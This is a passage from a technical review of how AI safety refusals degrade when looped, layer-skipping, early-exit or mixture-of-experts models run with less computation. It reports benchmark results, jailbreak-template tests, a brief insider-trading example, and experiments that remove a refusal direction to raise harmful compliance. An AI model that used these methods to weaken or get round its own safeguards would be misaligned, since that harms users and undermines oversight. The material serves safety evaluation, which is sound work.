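| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 0.664 | 0.400 | 0.264 | 0.270 | 0.585 | 0.433 |
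| | 2 | 0.716 | 0.151 | 0.565 | 0.236 | 0.881 | 0.700 |
| | 3 | 0.846 | 0.120 | 0.726 | 0.117 | 0.923 | 0.717 |
| | 4 | 0.887 | 0.150 | 0.737 | 0.079 | 0.923 | 0.783 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 0.306 | 0.173 | 0.133 | 0.622 | 0.377 | 0.308 |
| | 2 | 0.705 | 0.062 | 0.644 | 0.205 | 0.992 | 0.692 |
| | 3 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.785 | 0.054 | 0.996 | 0.792 |
| | 4 | 0.873 | 0.046 | 0.827 | 0.038 | 1.000 | 0.775 |
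| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 0.596 | 0.133 | 0.463 | 0.344 | 0.962 | 0.517 |
| | 2 | 0.862 | 0.061 | 0.801 | 0.054 | 1.000 | 0.783 |
| | 3 | 0.881 | 0.065 | 0.815 | 0.038 | 1.000 | 0.783 |
| | 4 | 0.885 | 0.050 | 0.834 | 0.035 | 1.000 | 0.800 |

When Ouro-1.4B-Thinking runs two loops instead of four, it keeps 89% of its maths accuracy (0.692 against 0.775), but its harmful compliance rises from 0.038 to 0.205. The filter removed only two of the 260 answers at two loops, so broken text can't explain the rise. An operator who checked only maths accuracy might well accept running the model at two loops.

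Azizi and colleagues describe the rise as a factor of 5.3, which is large partly because the starting rate is so low. In percentage points, the model's failure rate on maths problems rises by 8 and the rate at which it helps with harmful requests rises by 17, so safety still declines about twice as much as maths performance. Ouro-1.4B shows nearly the same pattern.

Cutting Ouro-2.6B-Thinking to two loops reduces its safety much less. It gave harmful help on 14 of the 260 prompts (5.4%), compared with 9 (3.5%) at its full depth of four loops. At one loop, the rate jumps to 34.4%, and 96% of the answers are still coherent. Safety therefore breaks down at different depths in models from the same family, so an evaluator can't assume that one model's minimum safe loop count applies to another.

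In one printed example, a user asks Ouro-2.6B-Thinking how to commit insider trading. At four loops, the model refuses. At one loop, it still writes in its reasoning that insider trading is illegal and that it should not give instructions, but its reply then lists three steps, surrounded by warnings. The steps are very general (find an insider, use the information, make the trade), and the judge labelled the answer as harmful help. Azizi and colleagues chose printed examples whose prompts had little potential for harm, so this one doesn't show how useful the other answers were.

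### Repeating the measurement in other ways

Changing the loop count also changes how long answers are and whether a reasoning model finishes thinking before it reaches the token limit. Azizi and colleagues used two further protocols to check for these effects.

The forced-answer protocol caps the thinking phase, inserts the marker that ends it, and scores only the reply that follows, so every prompt gets a real answer at every depth. The equal-length protocol takes those replies and, for each prompt, cuts them all to the length of the shortest, so that length can't differ between depths.

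Before filtering, the refusal gaps under plain generation and these two protocols agree to within 0.035 at two loops and above. At one loop they differ by up to 0.156, but the gap still falls sharply under all three. The equal-length runs are also the main source of results for Ouro-2.6B, which is missing from the table above. After filtering, the model's harmful compliance in these runs was 0.361 at one loop, 0.090 at two and 0.117 at three. Azizi and colleagues did not run this protocol on the model at four loops.

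They also relabeled the answers to harmful prompts with a larger judge, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, and repeated the sweep with random sampling instead of always choosing the most probable token. The next table shows the harmful compliance of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking under each method. Each row uses a separate protocol, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Method | 1 loop | 2 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
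| Plain generation, filtered | 0.622 | 0.205 | 0.038 |
| Plain generation, unfiltered | 0.558 | 0.208 | 0.038 |
| Coherent harmful answers as a share of all 260 | 0.235 | 0.204 | 0.038 |
| Larger judge, filtered | 0.469 | 0.163 | 0.027 |
| Sampling, mean of three runs, filtered | 0.332 | 0.210 | 0.068 |
| Equal length, filtered | 0.576 | 0.178 | 0.019 |

Going from four loops to two raises harmful compliance in every row, by a factor of three to nine. The one-loop result is much weaker evidence. The figure ranges from 0.235 to 0.622 depending on the method, the model writes coherently only 38% of the time at one loop, and the two judges agree on only 83% of the answers that pass the filter. The two-loop result is also more relevant, because the model's own gate averages about 2.4 loops even at its earliest-exit setting. Running one loop throughout would be an operator's choice.

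The last check generates no text, so it needs no judge or filter. For each harmful prompt, the benchmark supplies a sentence that begins to comply, along the lines of "Sure, here is how to". Azizi and colleagues compute how probable the model finds that sentence and a fixed refusal sentence after $k$ loops, and take the difference of the logarithms:

$$m_k(x) = \log p_k(\text{comply} \mid x) - \log p_k(\text{refuse} \mid x)$$

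They then calculate how much $m$ changes between four loops and one, on 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Subtracting the harmless change from the harmful one removes any general drift towards compliance:

| Model | Change, harmful | Change, harmless | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | +0.166 | −0.080 | +0.246 | 0.160 to 0.332 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | +0.440 | +0.137 | +0.303 | 0.214 to 0.391 |
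| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | −0.059 | −0.039 | −0.020 | −0.065 to 0.026 |

The two smaller models shift towards compliance specifically on harmful prompts. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking shows no such shift, even though its generated answers became about ten times as likely to be harmful.

The measure is probably too crude to settle the question for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. At full depth, the model assigns the complying sentence a higher probability than the refusal on 60% of harmful prompts, but it helps with only 3.5%. A reasoning model normally starts by thinking, so the probability of one particular opening may have little to do with whether the reply ends up helping. The evidence for this model therefore depends on generated text and a judge.

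### Other tests of the same models

When Zhu and colleagues released Ouro in 2025, they had already found that it gets safer with more loops, and presented this as an advantage of looping. They used HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful prompts in 11 categories. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmful rate is the share of answers that scored 5. This rate fell as the loop count rose, and it kept falling from five to eight loops, although the models were trained with only four. At four loops, three of the 330 answers from Ouro-1.4B-Thinking scored 5 (a rate of 0.009), as did one from Ouro-2.6B-Thinking (0.003).

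These rates are lower than those in the sweep, but the tests differ in almost every respect. HEx-PHI counts a response as harmful only if it gets the worst score. Zhu and colleagues also limited the base models to 128 tokens and gave the Thinking models up to 8,192, so the base and Thinking results aren't directly comparable with each other either. The two tests agree on the direction of the effect.

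The improvement beyond four loops may partly reflect lost ability. *Depth-recurrent LM probe artifacts*, a set of raw measurements published on Hugging Face, reports Ouro-1.4B's accuracy on the full GSM8K test at up to 20 loops. Accuracy peaks at 0.790 with four loops, falls to 0.707 with eight, and is close to zero with 20, where the model no longer finishes its answers. An ability test is therefore as necessary when a sweep goes above the trained depth as when it goes below.

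Wang and colleagues also ran harmful prompts from four benchmarks without any attack. They describe harm as falling with depth, but their numbers for the released models don't fall steadily:

| Model | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 25.9% | 39.3% | 26.9% | 24.4% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 41.1% | 21.7% | 29.6% | 28.3% |

Ouro-1.4B is most harmful at two loops, and hardly more harmful at one loop than at four. Despite an apparent contradiction, this resembles Azizi and colleagues' results when broken answers count as harmless (15.8%, 20.8%, 10.8% and 7.3% for one to four loops), which also peak at two loops. The HarmBench classifier, used as the judge, is instructed to ignore vague or very short instances of harm, so it probably counts much of the broken text that Ouro-1.4B writes at one loop as harmless. For Ouro-2.6B, harm is lowest at two loops and slightly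 higher at three, as in Azizi and colleagues' equal-length runs.

The two teams used different judges and prompts that only partly overlapped, so these shared irregularities are probably real. They are a good reason to test every loop count rather than only the highest and lowest. The rates themselves are not comparable between the teams. At four loops, Wang and colleagues' figure for Ouro-1.4B is about three times that of Azizi and colleagues, so combining one team's shallow rate with the other's full-depth rate could lead to almost any conclusion.

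The teams' results differ more clearly on over-refusal. In Azizi and colleagues' sweep, Ouro-1.4B refuses 40% of harmless prompts at one loop and 15% at four. Wang and colleagues found that refusals rose from 4.0% at one loop to 10.1% at four on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The two teams used different prompts and also counted refusals differently. Wang and colleagues counted only explicit refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, while Azizi and colleagues' judge labelled even the damaged Qwen3-1.7B's invented words as a refusal. If the judge also labelled muddled one-loop answers from Ouro as refusals, the model's true refusal rate on the sweep's harmless prompts at one loop is below 40%.

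### Huginn and a longer range of depths

Huginn-0125 is not very safe as released. At its normal depth of 32 loops, about a third of its answers to harmful requests pass the filter, and 45.5% of those help with the request. Azizi and colleagues therefore gave the model safety training before testing it. They trained a small set of added weights on 1,200 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 1,200 ordinary examples, applying the training signal only to the output of the last loop, as is standard.

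This worked at full depth, where harmful compliance fell to 0.031. The rate was the same at 16 loops and 0.040 at eight. At four loops it was 0.194, about six times the full-depth rate, and 84% of answers were coherent. At two loops it was 0.432, but the filter kept fewer than half of the answers.

The trained Huginn can run at a quarter of its normal loop count with almost no loss of safety, whereas Ouro-1.4B is already much less safe at half. This is another reason not to rely on general rules such as "half the depth is safe". Huginn also gives the clearest evidence about the cause, because Azizi and colleagues know exactly what safety training it received. They trained the last loop to refuse, and the refusals didn't carry over to the shallowest depths. Training at randomly chosen depths gives a different result, which is covered in the discussion of repairs.

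### Does refusal go before ability?

Azizi and colleagues claim that fewer loops remove refusal faster than they remove other abilities. To test this, they divide the one-loop refusal gap $\mathcal{D}_1$ by the full-depth gap $\mathcal{D}_4$, do the same with maths accuracy $A$, and subtract:

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathcal{D}_1}{\mathcal{D}_4} - \frac{A_1}{A_4}$$

Ouro-1.4B-Thinking keeps 16% of its refusal gap and 40% of its maths accuracy, so $\Delta$ is about −0.24. A negative value means that the model lost a larger share of its refusal gap than of its maths accuracy.

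The same calculation on two ordinary models with one or two layers removed served as a control. Without it, the loss of refusal could be an effect of giving any model less computation.

| Model | What ran | Maths accuracy kept | Refusal gap kept | $\Delta$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 of 4 loops | 0.553 | 0.359 | −0.194 | −0.406 to 0.017 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 of 4 loops | 0.398 | 0.161 | −0.237 | −0.430 to −0.046 |
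| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 of 4 loops | 0.646 | 0.555 | −0.090 | −0.250 to 0.072 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27 of 28 layers | 0.864 | 0.975 | +0.111 | −0.074 to 0.286 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26 of 28 layers | 0.625 | 0.894 | +0.269 | 0.075 to 0.468 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27 of 28 layers | 0.513 | 0.809 | +0.297 | 0.062 to 0.568 |

All three Ouro models have a negative $\Delta$, but the interval excludes zero only for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. That is also the model whose one-loop answers are mostly broken, which leaves 98 harmful and 75 harmless prompts to compare. Without the filter, the interval also excludes zero for Ouro-1.4B. Azizi and colleagues report the filtered result in their main text because it is less favourable to their claim.

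The result for Ouro-1.4B also depends on how one measures maths ability. *Depth-recurrent LM probe artifacts* reports an accuracy of 0.203 at one loop, where Azizi and colleagues found 0.433. A sample of 120 problems is too large for chance alone to explain the difference, so it presumably comes from the prompts or the way of extracting answers. With the lower figure, the model keeps about 26% of its maths ability but 36% of its refusal gap, which reverses the order. It is therefore plausible but not established that, at one loop, the model loses refusal before ability. It is much clearer that the model loses a large amount of refusal, and this matters more for most safety decisions.

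As layers are removed, the ordinary models lose ability before they lose safety. With two layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B still separates harmful from harmless requests nearly as well as before, but it solves far fewer maths problems and only 35% of its answers are coherent. With six removed, it solves under 2% of the problems. Harmful compliance on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct does not exceed 0.011 at any number of layers removed. On Qwen3-1.7B it reaches 0.270 with four layers removed, but only 37 answers pass the filter, and the unfiltered rate of 0.100 is close to the intact model's 0.088.

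Losing computation doesn't always make a model more willing to help with harmful requests, but the Qwen control can't show that looping itself is why Ouro loses its refusals at lower loop counts. Ouro's pretraining included a prediction loss at every loop, so the model learned to produce usable text from one, two or three loops, whereas the Qwen models were never trained to work with missing layers. A model has to stay competent to give harmful help. An ordinary network trained to exit early might lose its refusals in the same way as Ouro, so comparing the two would be a fairer test.

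### What the later loops contribute

The reasoning text in the insider-trading example suggests that a model at one loop can still detect a harmful request. Azizi and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple linear classifier that they trained on the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. They measured the probe's performance by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

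They also calculated a refusal direction for each loop, by taking the average internal state over the prompts that the model refused and subtracting the average over those it complied with:

$$u = \bar{h}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{h}_{\text{complied}}$$

The cosine similarity between the direction at a given loop and the direction at loop four measures how far the direction has settled. A value of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

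| Model | Probe AUC, 1 loop | Probe AUC, 4 loops | Cosine, 1 loop | Cosine, 2 loops | Cosine, 3 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.960 | 0.982 | 0.412 | 0.801 | 0.982 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.967 | 0.986 | 0.486 | 0.910 | 0.989 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.842 | 0.965 | 0.996 |

The probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly after one loop, but the refusal direction is still far from its final position in the two smaller models. Azizi and colleagues conclude that the shallow model has the information about harm but lacks the step that turns it into a refusal. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, whose direction settles earliest, also keeps the most refusal at one loop. The other two models fit this pattern less well, since Ouro-1.4B-Thinking has the higher cosine of the two but loses more refusal.

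A probe's high AUC is weak evidence on its own that the model understands anything, because the probe can pick up cues that the model doesn't use. Qwen3-1.7B with half its layers removed solves almost no maths problems and refuses nearly everything, yet a probe on its internal state has an AUC of 0.975.

Zhu and colleagues had interpreted their results differently. They plotted the internal states of Ouro-1.4B for 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, using the two directions in which the states vary most. The two groups moved further apart with each loop, and most unsafe answers came from prompts near the boundary. The researchers suggested that the model gives unsafe answers when it has trouble telling harmful questions from harmless ones. The observations are compatible, because a probe can use any direction in the internal state, including one along which the states vary too little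 to show in such a plot. The explanations still differ, and only changing the internal state can show which direction the model relies on.

Azizi and colleagues made two such changes. They removed the refusal direction at full depth, and they added a multiple $\alpha$ of it at one loop. With $\hat{u}$ as $u$ scaled to length one, the altered states are

$$h_{\text{removed}} = h - (h \cdot \hat{u})\,\hat{u}, \qquad h_{\text{added}} = h + \alpha u$$

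Removing the direction cut Ouro-1.4B's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 0.950 to 0.130 and raised harmful compliance from 0.050 to 0.850. Refusals of harmless prompts fell only from 0.150 to 0.050, so the refusal gap shrank from 0.800 to 0.080. (These experiments have their own baselines, which differ slightly from the sweep's.) Removal had much less effect on the Thinking models. The smaller one's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 0.980 to 0.750, and the larger one's from 0.950 to 0.890. At full depth, Ouro-1.4B depends heavily on this one direction, while the Thinking models must have other ways to refuse, perhaps through their written reasoning.

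Adding the direction at one loop gave the best result on Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the refusal rate rose from 0.320 to 0.910 on harmful prompts and from 0.490 to 0.690 on harmless ones, so the gap between them (harmful minus harmless) rose from −0.170 to 0.220. Adding a random direction of the same length raised the gap to −0.050, so roughly a third of the improvement could come from disturbing the state in any direction.

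The same change made Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The gap between the two refusal rates barely moved, from −0.100 to −0.050 for Ouro-1.4B and from 0.350 to 0.370 for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, so the models regained refusal without getting much better at limiting it to harmful requests.

Research on ordinary models makes this unsurprising. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues pushed the internal states of several Qwen and Llama models along a refusal direction or a separate harmfulness direction. Either push made the models refuse harmless instructions. When asked whether the instruction could cause harm, the models tended to say that it could after a push along the harmfulness direction, but generally still said that it couldn't after a push along the refusal direction.

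Adding $\alpha u$ also shifts every prompt by the same amount, so it leaves the distance between harmful and harmless prompts unchanged. It can widen the refusal gap only if more harmful than harmless prompts lie just short of the point where the model refuses, as may have happened in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking.

The behavioural change is surprisingly large, given how little the later loops alter most words. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) examined eight looped models loop by loop. In six of them, including all four Ouro checkpoints, 76% to 89% of the generated tokens already had their final top choice after the first loop. But small differences add up over an answer. If each token independently had a 76% to 89% chance of staying the same, the first ten tokens would all match in only 6% to 31% of answers. Whether a model refuses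 often depends on those opening words, and changing one of them can lead to a different answer.

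## Testing which layers and experts are skipped

A layer-skipping model can run different layers for two tokens even when it runs the same number of layers for each. Li and Harris tested whether such differences affect safety, using FlexiDepth and DiffSkip, two layer-skipping versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They found that which layers the model skips, and in which phase it skips them, can affect safety more than how many it skips.

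### Comparison with the full-depth model

FlexiDepth can skip whole layers in the second half of the network, layers 17 to 32. DiffSkip skips only the feed-forward part of a layer and keeps the attention part, which reads from other tokens. Li and Harris gave both models and the original model the same harmful and harmless prompts, and the judge WildGuard labelled the answers.

| Test set | Full depth | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip |
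|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmful answers* | | | |
| StrongREJECT, plain requests | 0.32% | 1.60% | 2.24% |
| HarmBench, plain requests | 3.77% | 11.95% | 11.95% |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial prompts | 8.33% | 41.67% | 31.25% |
| JailbreakBench with attacks | 4.50% | 41.00% | 34.50% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | 9.00% | 55.44% | 45.56% |
| *Refusals of harmless prompts* | | | |
| XSTest | 4.40% | 12.00% | 12.00% |
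| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts | 21.88% | 5.47% | 7.81% |
| *Accuracy* | | | |
| MMLU | 66.95% | 65.52% | 63.43% |
| GSM8K | 70.36% | 65.66% | 63.28% |

FlexiDepth loses 1.4 points on MMLU but gives five times as many harmful answers on WildJailbreak. Tests with plain requests barely detect the problem, since harmful answers rise by only eight points even on HarmBench.

FlexiDepth refuses more of XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding questions than the original model does, but far fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which are written in the style of jailbreaks. An evaluator who used only XSTest would miss that FlexiDepth has become more compliant with jailbreak-style prompts in general, including the harmless ones. The harmless set should therefore match the harmful set in style.

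The WildJailbreak percentages for harmful prompts correspond to 8 answers out of 96 for the original model, 40 for FlexiDepth and 30 for DiffSkip. Li and Harris mention a fixed set of 96 requests elsewhere in the paper. With 96 prompts, the 95% Wilson intervals are 4.3% to 15.6% for the original, 32.3% to 51.7% for FlexiDepth and 22.9% to 41.1% for DiffSkip. Both increases over the original are too large to be chance, but the difference between FlexiDepth and DiffSkip could be due to chance.

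The part of a layer that the model skips may also matter. Li and Harris tested three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made with another method, Router-Tuning. On plain HarmBench requests, harmful answers rose from 4.4% to 34.6% when the router skipped attention, 42.1% when it skipped the feed-forward part and 81.1% when it skipped whole layers. The feed-forward version solved slightly more GSM8K problems than the original (73.5% against 70.7%), so a maths test would not have revealed the rise in harmful answers.

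### Restoring layers by phase

Li and Harris forced FlexiDepth to run the layers it would have skipped, first only during prefill, then only during decoding, and then during both, to find at which stage it stops refusing.

| Phase with all layers running | Harmful, WildJailbreak | Harmful, HarmBench | Refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (normal FlexiDepth) | 41.67% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Prefill | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
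| Decoding | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| Both | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

Restoring prefill removes most of the harmful answers but more than doubles refusals of harmless questions. Restoring both phases is about as safe and causes far fewer of these refusals. Part of the improvement from restoring prefill alone may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse, which can't be detected by testing only harmful prompts.

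The first row seems to have been copied from the main comparison and to use different prompts from the rows below it. Its rate of 41.67% can't come from 250 prompts. The lower rows' rates of 9.6%, 36.4% and 7.6% can't come from 96 prompts, but they fit 24, 91 and 19 answers out of 250. If the restored rates do come from 250 prompts, their intervals are 6.5% to 13.9% for prefill, 30.7% to 42.5% for decoding and 4.9% to 11.6% for both. The prefill effect is large enough to hold despite a change of prompts, but the apparent five-point gain from decoding may not be real.

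The XSTest column is more consistent, because all four rates correspond to whole numbers of refusals out of 250 prompts. The interval for the over-refusal rate is 8.5% to 16.6% for normal FlexiDepth and 22.4% to 33.4% with prefill restored. These intervals don't overlap, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

With both phases restored, FlexiDepth should behave like the original Llama if skipping is the only difference between them. It comes close, but it refuses 7.2% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 4.4% for the original. There is probably another small difference in the modified model or in how it was run.

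### Restoring one layer at a time

Restoring a whole phase adds many layers at once, so the effect could come from the amount of computation alone. Li and Harris therefore restored one layer at a time, from 17 to 32, in each phase separately and in both together, while the router controlled the rest. With no layers restored, FlexiDepth gave harmful answers to 50.0% of the prompts in this experiment.

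| Layer restored | Phase | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | prefill | 21.9% |
| 20 | prefill | 21.9% |
| 23 | prefill | 46.9% |
| 32 | prefill | 50.0% |
| 18 | decoding | 50.0% |
| 18 | both | 21.9% |

Restoring a single layer during prefill can remove more than half of the harmful answers, while restoring another changes nothing. These restorations don't quite add equal amounts of computation, though, because restoring a layer adds computation only for the tokens that would have skipped it. If the router almost always ran layer 32 anyway, restoring it would do almost nothing. Evaluations should therefore report each layer's skip rate next to its effect.

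These percentages fit 16, 7 and 15 answers out of 32, the smallest possible sample, but they also fit samples of 64 or 96 prompts. The baseline of 50.0% shows that the prompts differ from those in the main comparison. With 32 prompts, the interval is 33.6% to 66.4% before restoring layer 18 and 11.0% to 38.8% after. With 96 prompts, it would be 40.2% to 59.8% before and 14.8% to 31.1% after.

Checking whether the intervals overlap is a weak test here because the prompts are the same before and after. If 9 of 32 answers became safe and none became harmful, chance alone would produce a change that lopsided about 0.4% of the time. But picking the best of 48 combinations of layer and phase makes a lucky result much more likely. Layers 18 and 20 gave the same improvement, which is some reassurance, though I would still treat the exact layers as candidates to confirm on new prompts.

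A second experiment suggests that these layers help the model refuse once it has detected harm. A probe at layer 16 could separate harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.946. Yet for 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the model gave a harmful answer even though a probe at layer 20 classified the prompt as harmful. In one example, the model refused to write a fake news report about a disaster when layer 21 ran, but wrote it when that layer was skipped. Azizi and colleagues found something similar in Ouro, where one loop was enough to detect harm but often not enough to refuse.

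Such reversals are rare. Li and Harris counted only cases where two judges agreed. They found six combinations of prompt and layer in which skipping one layer turned a refusal into harmful help, and one in which running a skipped layer turned harmful help into a refusal. Another 170 refusals stayed the same. An evaluator who tests single layers on only a few prompts could easily see no effect.

The sensitive layers in one model are a poor guide to those in another. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports experiments that transplanted weights within two model families and found that refusal depended mostly on feed-forward weights, especially in layers 8 to 11. FlexiDepth never skips those layers. Also, the weights that store refusal behaviour may not be the ones whose absence does the most damage under a particular router.

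### A procedure for layer-skipping models

The same experiments, with the sampling problems fixed, give a procedure that anyone with the weights can follow:

1. Run the full-depth original and the layer-skipping model on the same prompts with the same decoding. Include harmful prompts, harmless prompts in the same style, and an ability test.
2. Restore all layers in both phases. If the results don't return to those of the original, something other than skipping has changed.
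3. Restore all layers during prefill only, then during decoding only.
4. Restore one layer at a time in the phase that mattered, and log how many tokens had been skipping it.
5. Repeat the test on new prompts for the few layers with the largest effects. Then do the reverse, and skip only those layers in the full-depth model.

Evaluators should report harmful compliance, over-refusal and the share of repetitive answers for each run. For FlexiDepth, the first three steps take five runs in total and the fourth takes 16. With the 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from Azizi and colleagues' sweep, these 21 runs produce 9,660 answers, about five times as many as for an Ouro model.

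Testing layers one at a time can't reveal every problem, because two layers may matter only together. To account for this, Li and Harris also try small combinations of changes when they train SafeDepth, their safer router. Testing all pairs of 16 layers would take 120 more runs, so it makes sense to start with pairs of layers that had some effect alone.

### Repetitive answers

DiffSkip's harmful-answer rate of 31.25% is much harder to interpret than FlexiDepth's 41.67%, because 88 of DiffSkip's 96 answers on WildJailbreak (91.67%) were repetitive. They averaged 1,022 tokens, under a limit of 1,024. Only eight answers were not repetitive, so at least 22 of the 30 that the judge called harmful were repetitive. If an evaluator counted all repetitive answers as harmless, DiffSkip's rate would be at most 8.3%, no higher than the full-depth model's.

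Counting them that way would probably be wrong. DiffSkip was also repetitive on 94.9% of GSM8K problems but still solved 63.3% of them, so at least 58% of its answers were both correct and repetitive. The model presumably often gives a proper answer and then fails to stop, in which case a harmful answer could contain real help before the repetition starts.

By contrast, ShortGPT, a version of the same Llama model with eight layers permanently removed, was repetitive on 96.5% of GSM8K problems and solved only 2.1%. The judge labelled 60.4% of its WildJailbreak answers as harmful and 76.8% of its answers to harmless XSTest questions as refusals. Both rates probably reflect how the judge handles broken text more than how the model behaves.

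A filter applied to whole answers, like the one Azizi and colleagues used, would discard most answers from both models. For a model like DiffSkip, it is better to cut each answer where the repetition begins, judge what comes before, and have a person read a sample. Publishing the rate with and without the repetitive answers shows how much this choice affects it. The choice hardly matters for FlexiDepth because only 4 of its 96 answers were repetitive, so at least 36 of the 40 harmful ones were not.

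### Early exit from an image encoder

In a vision-language model, depth can also vary in the image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors that the language model reads together with the text. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the encoder stops early and the language model runs in full.

Bachu and colleagues' most detailed results are for LLaVA-1.5, which has a 24-layer encoder and normally uses the vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer. They tested the vectors from each encoder layer in turn. Every prompt combined a harmful written request with a harmless picture, such as a photo of cars or a city skyline, and Llama Guard judged the responses.

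| Encoder layers used | Harmful, custom prompts | Harmful, miniJailbreak-V28K | Harmful, AdvBench with photos | Accuracy on picture questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75.38% | 53.79% | 83.33% | 24.80% |
| 9–16 | 70.00% | 49.33% | 53.53% | 47.25% |
| 17–24 | 48.50% | 48.62% | 51.20% | 74.14% |

The written request and the language model were the same in every row, so the rise comes entirely from the vectors of an irrelevant picture. Bachu and colleagues suggest that safety training covers the kind of vectors that the normal layer produces but not those from other layers. They also found harmful answers after early exits in LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision.

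The size of the effect is less certain. The last group includes the layer that the model normally uses, so the averages contain no separate baseline. On miniJailbreak-V28K, the first and last groups differ by only five points. The 100 custom prompts combine ten harmful texts with ten pictures, so they are much less informative than 100 different requests.

Llama Guard probably exaggerates the danger of the earliest exits too. It labelled one LLaVA-1.5 response unsafe when the model, exiting at layer 7, was asked for bomb-making instructions. The output stated that the model could make a bomb but gave no instructions. Bachu and colleagues also scored answers with a reward model trained on human preferences, where higher is better. On the custom prompts, the first group averaged 0.57 and the last group −0.52, the reverse of Llama Guard's order.

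An evaluator of such a model should log the encoder's exit layer separately from the language model's depth. Running a blank picture through the encoder at full depth would be a useful control. If that also raises harmful compliance, the cause may be the lack of a recognisable picture rather than the early exit.

### Running fewer experts

The operator of a mixture-of-experts model can save time by running fewer experts for each token, which takes one line of configuration in vLLM. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects safety in nine models, using 472 harmful requests, both plain and inside published jailbreak templates. They kept about two thirds of the usual number of experts, rounded up, a fraction that earlier work had recommended based on accuracy.

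With a template that forbids apologies and disclaimers, the share of harmful answers rose from 46.6% to 65.0% on Qwen1.5-MoE. It rose by 9.5 points on OLMoE and 6.6 points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while accuracy on MMLU fell by less than two points. Two other models, Moonlight and Qwen3-30B, became slightly safer. Qwen1.5-MoE's overall rate didn't change on plain requests.

These results have better controls than most in this field. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran the unmodified models with the prompts in a different order, and the rates changed by at most 2.75 points. Two people labelled the Qwen1.5-MoE answers without knowing which version had produced each one, and found a rise of 13.6 points in clearly harmful answers. A compressed version of the same model lost more accuracy but became safer, so the rise isn't simply a side effect of weakening the model.

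The number of experts predicts safety no better than the number of layers does. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues compared three rules that keep about the same number of experts per generated token. The table gives the change in harmful answers in percentage points, with the same template:

| Rule | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a fixed, smaller number for every token | +18.4 | +6.6 | +9.5 |
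| Drop experts that score far below the top one | −1.9 | +1.3 | +1.9 |
| Keep experts until their combined score passes a threshold | +30.1 | +11.2 | +8.9 |

The second rule, whose changes are small enough to be due to chance, keeps more experts than the first at the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the first token of its answer. On Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 of the 101 answers that turned harmful under the first rule already differed from the original at that first answer token. When the three models ran all their experts on the prompt and the first answer token, and fewer afterwards, at most 0.9 points of the increase in harmful answers remained on any of them.

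This agrees with FlexiDepth's results on prefill, which came from different researchers and a different architecture. It also shows that "prefill" is too broad a category. On OLMoE, almost all of the increase came from prompt tokens before the last one, compared with about 40% on Qwen1.5-MoE. On DeepSeek-MoE-16B, the first token didn't account for the effect. An evaluator should vary the number of experts separately for the earlier prompt tokens, the last prompt token and the rest of the answer.

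### Does refusal depend on particular experts?

Even if a model always uses the same number of experts, its safety may depend on which ones it uses. If only a few experts produced refusals, a prompt that wasn't routed to them would be riskier, and a safety test would need to include such prompts.

Early evidence suggested that refusals depend heavily on a few experts. *SAFEx* (2025) reports that disabling 12 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its refusal rate by 22%. Results from 2026 are more mixed. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) found only subtle differences in routing, spread over many experts. It took 176 of Mixtral's 256 experts to account for 80% of the routing on harmless prompts, and 174 on harmful ones, but this comparison used only ten prompts of each kind. In two further tests, disabling five experts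 cut refusals from 24 to 14 and from 34 to 22 out of 100, but the starting counts differed by 10 between the tests, about as much as the effect.

*Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* (Siddiky, Zhu and Dong, 2026) also found heavy overlap in a larger comparison, covering the routes of 500 harmless and 500 harmful prompts in five models. In each model, the two groups shared four to seven of their ten most-used experts. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between their routes, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, was at most 0.041. The paper also reports that how often a model uses an expert is a poor guide to that expert's influence on refusals.

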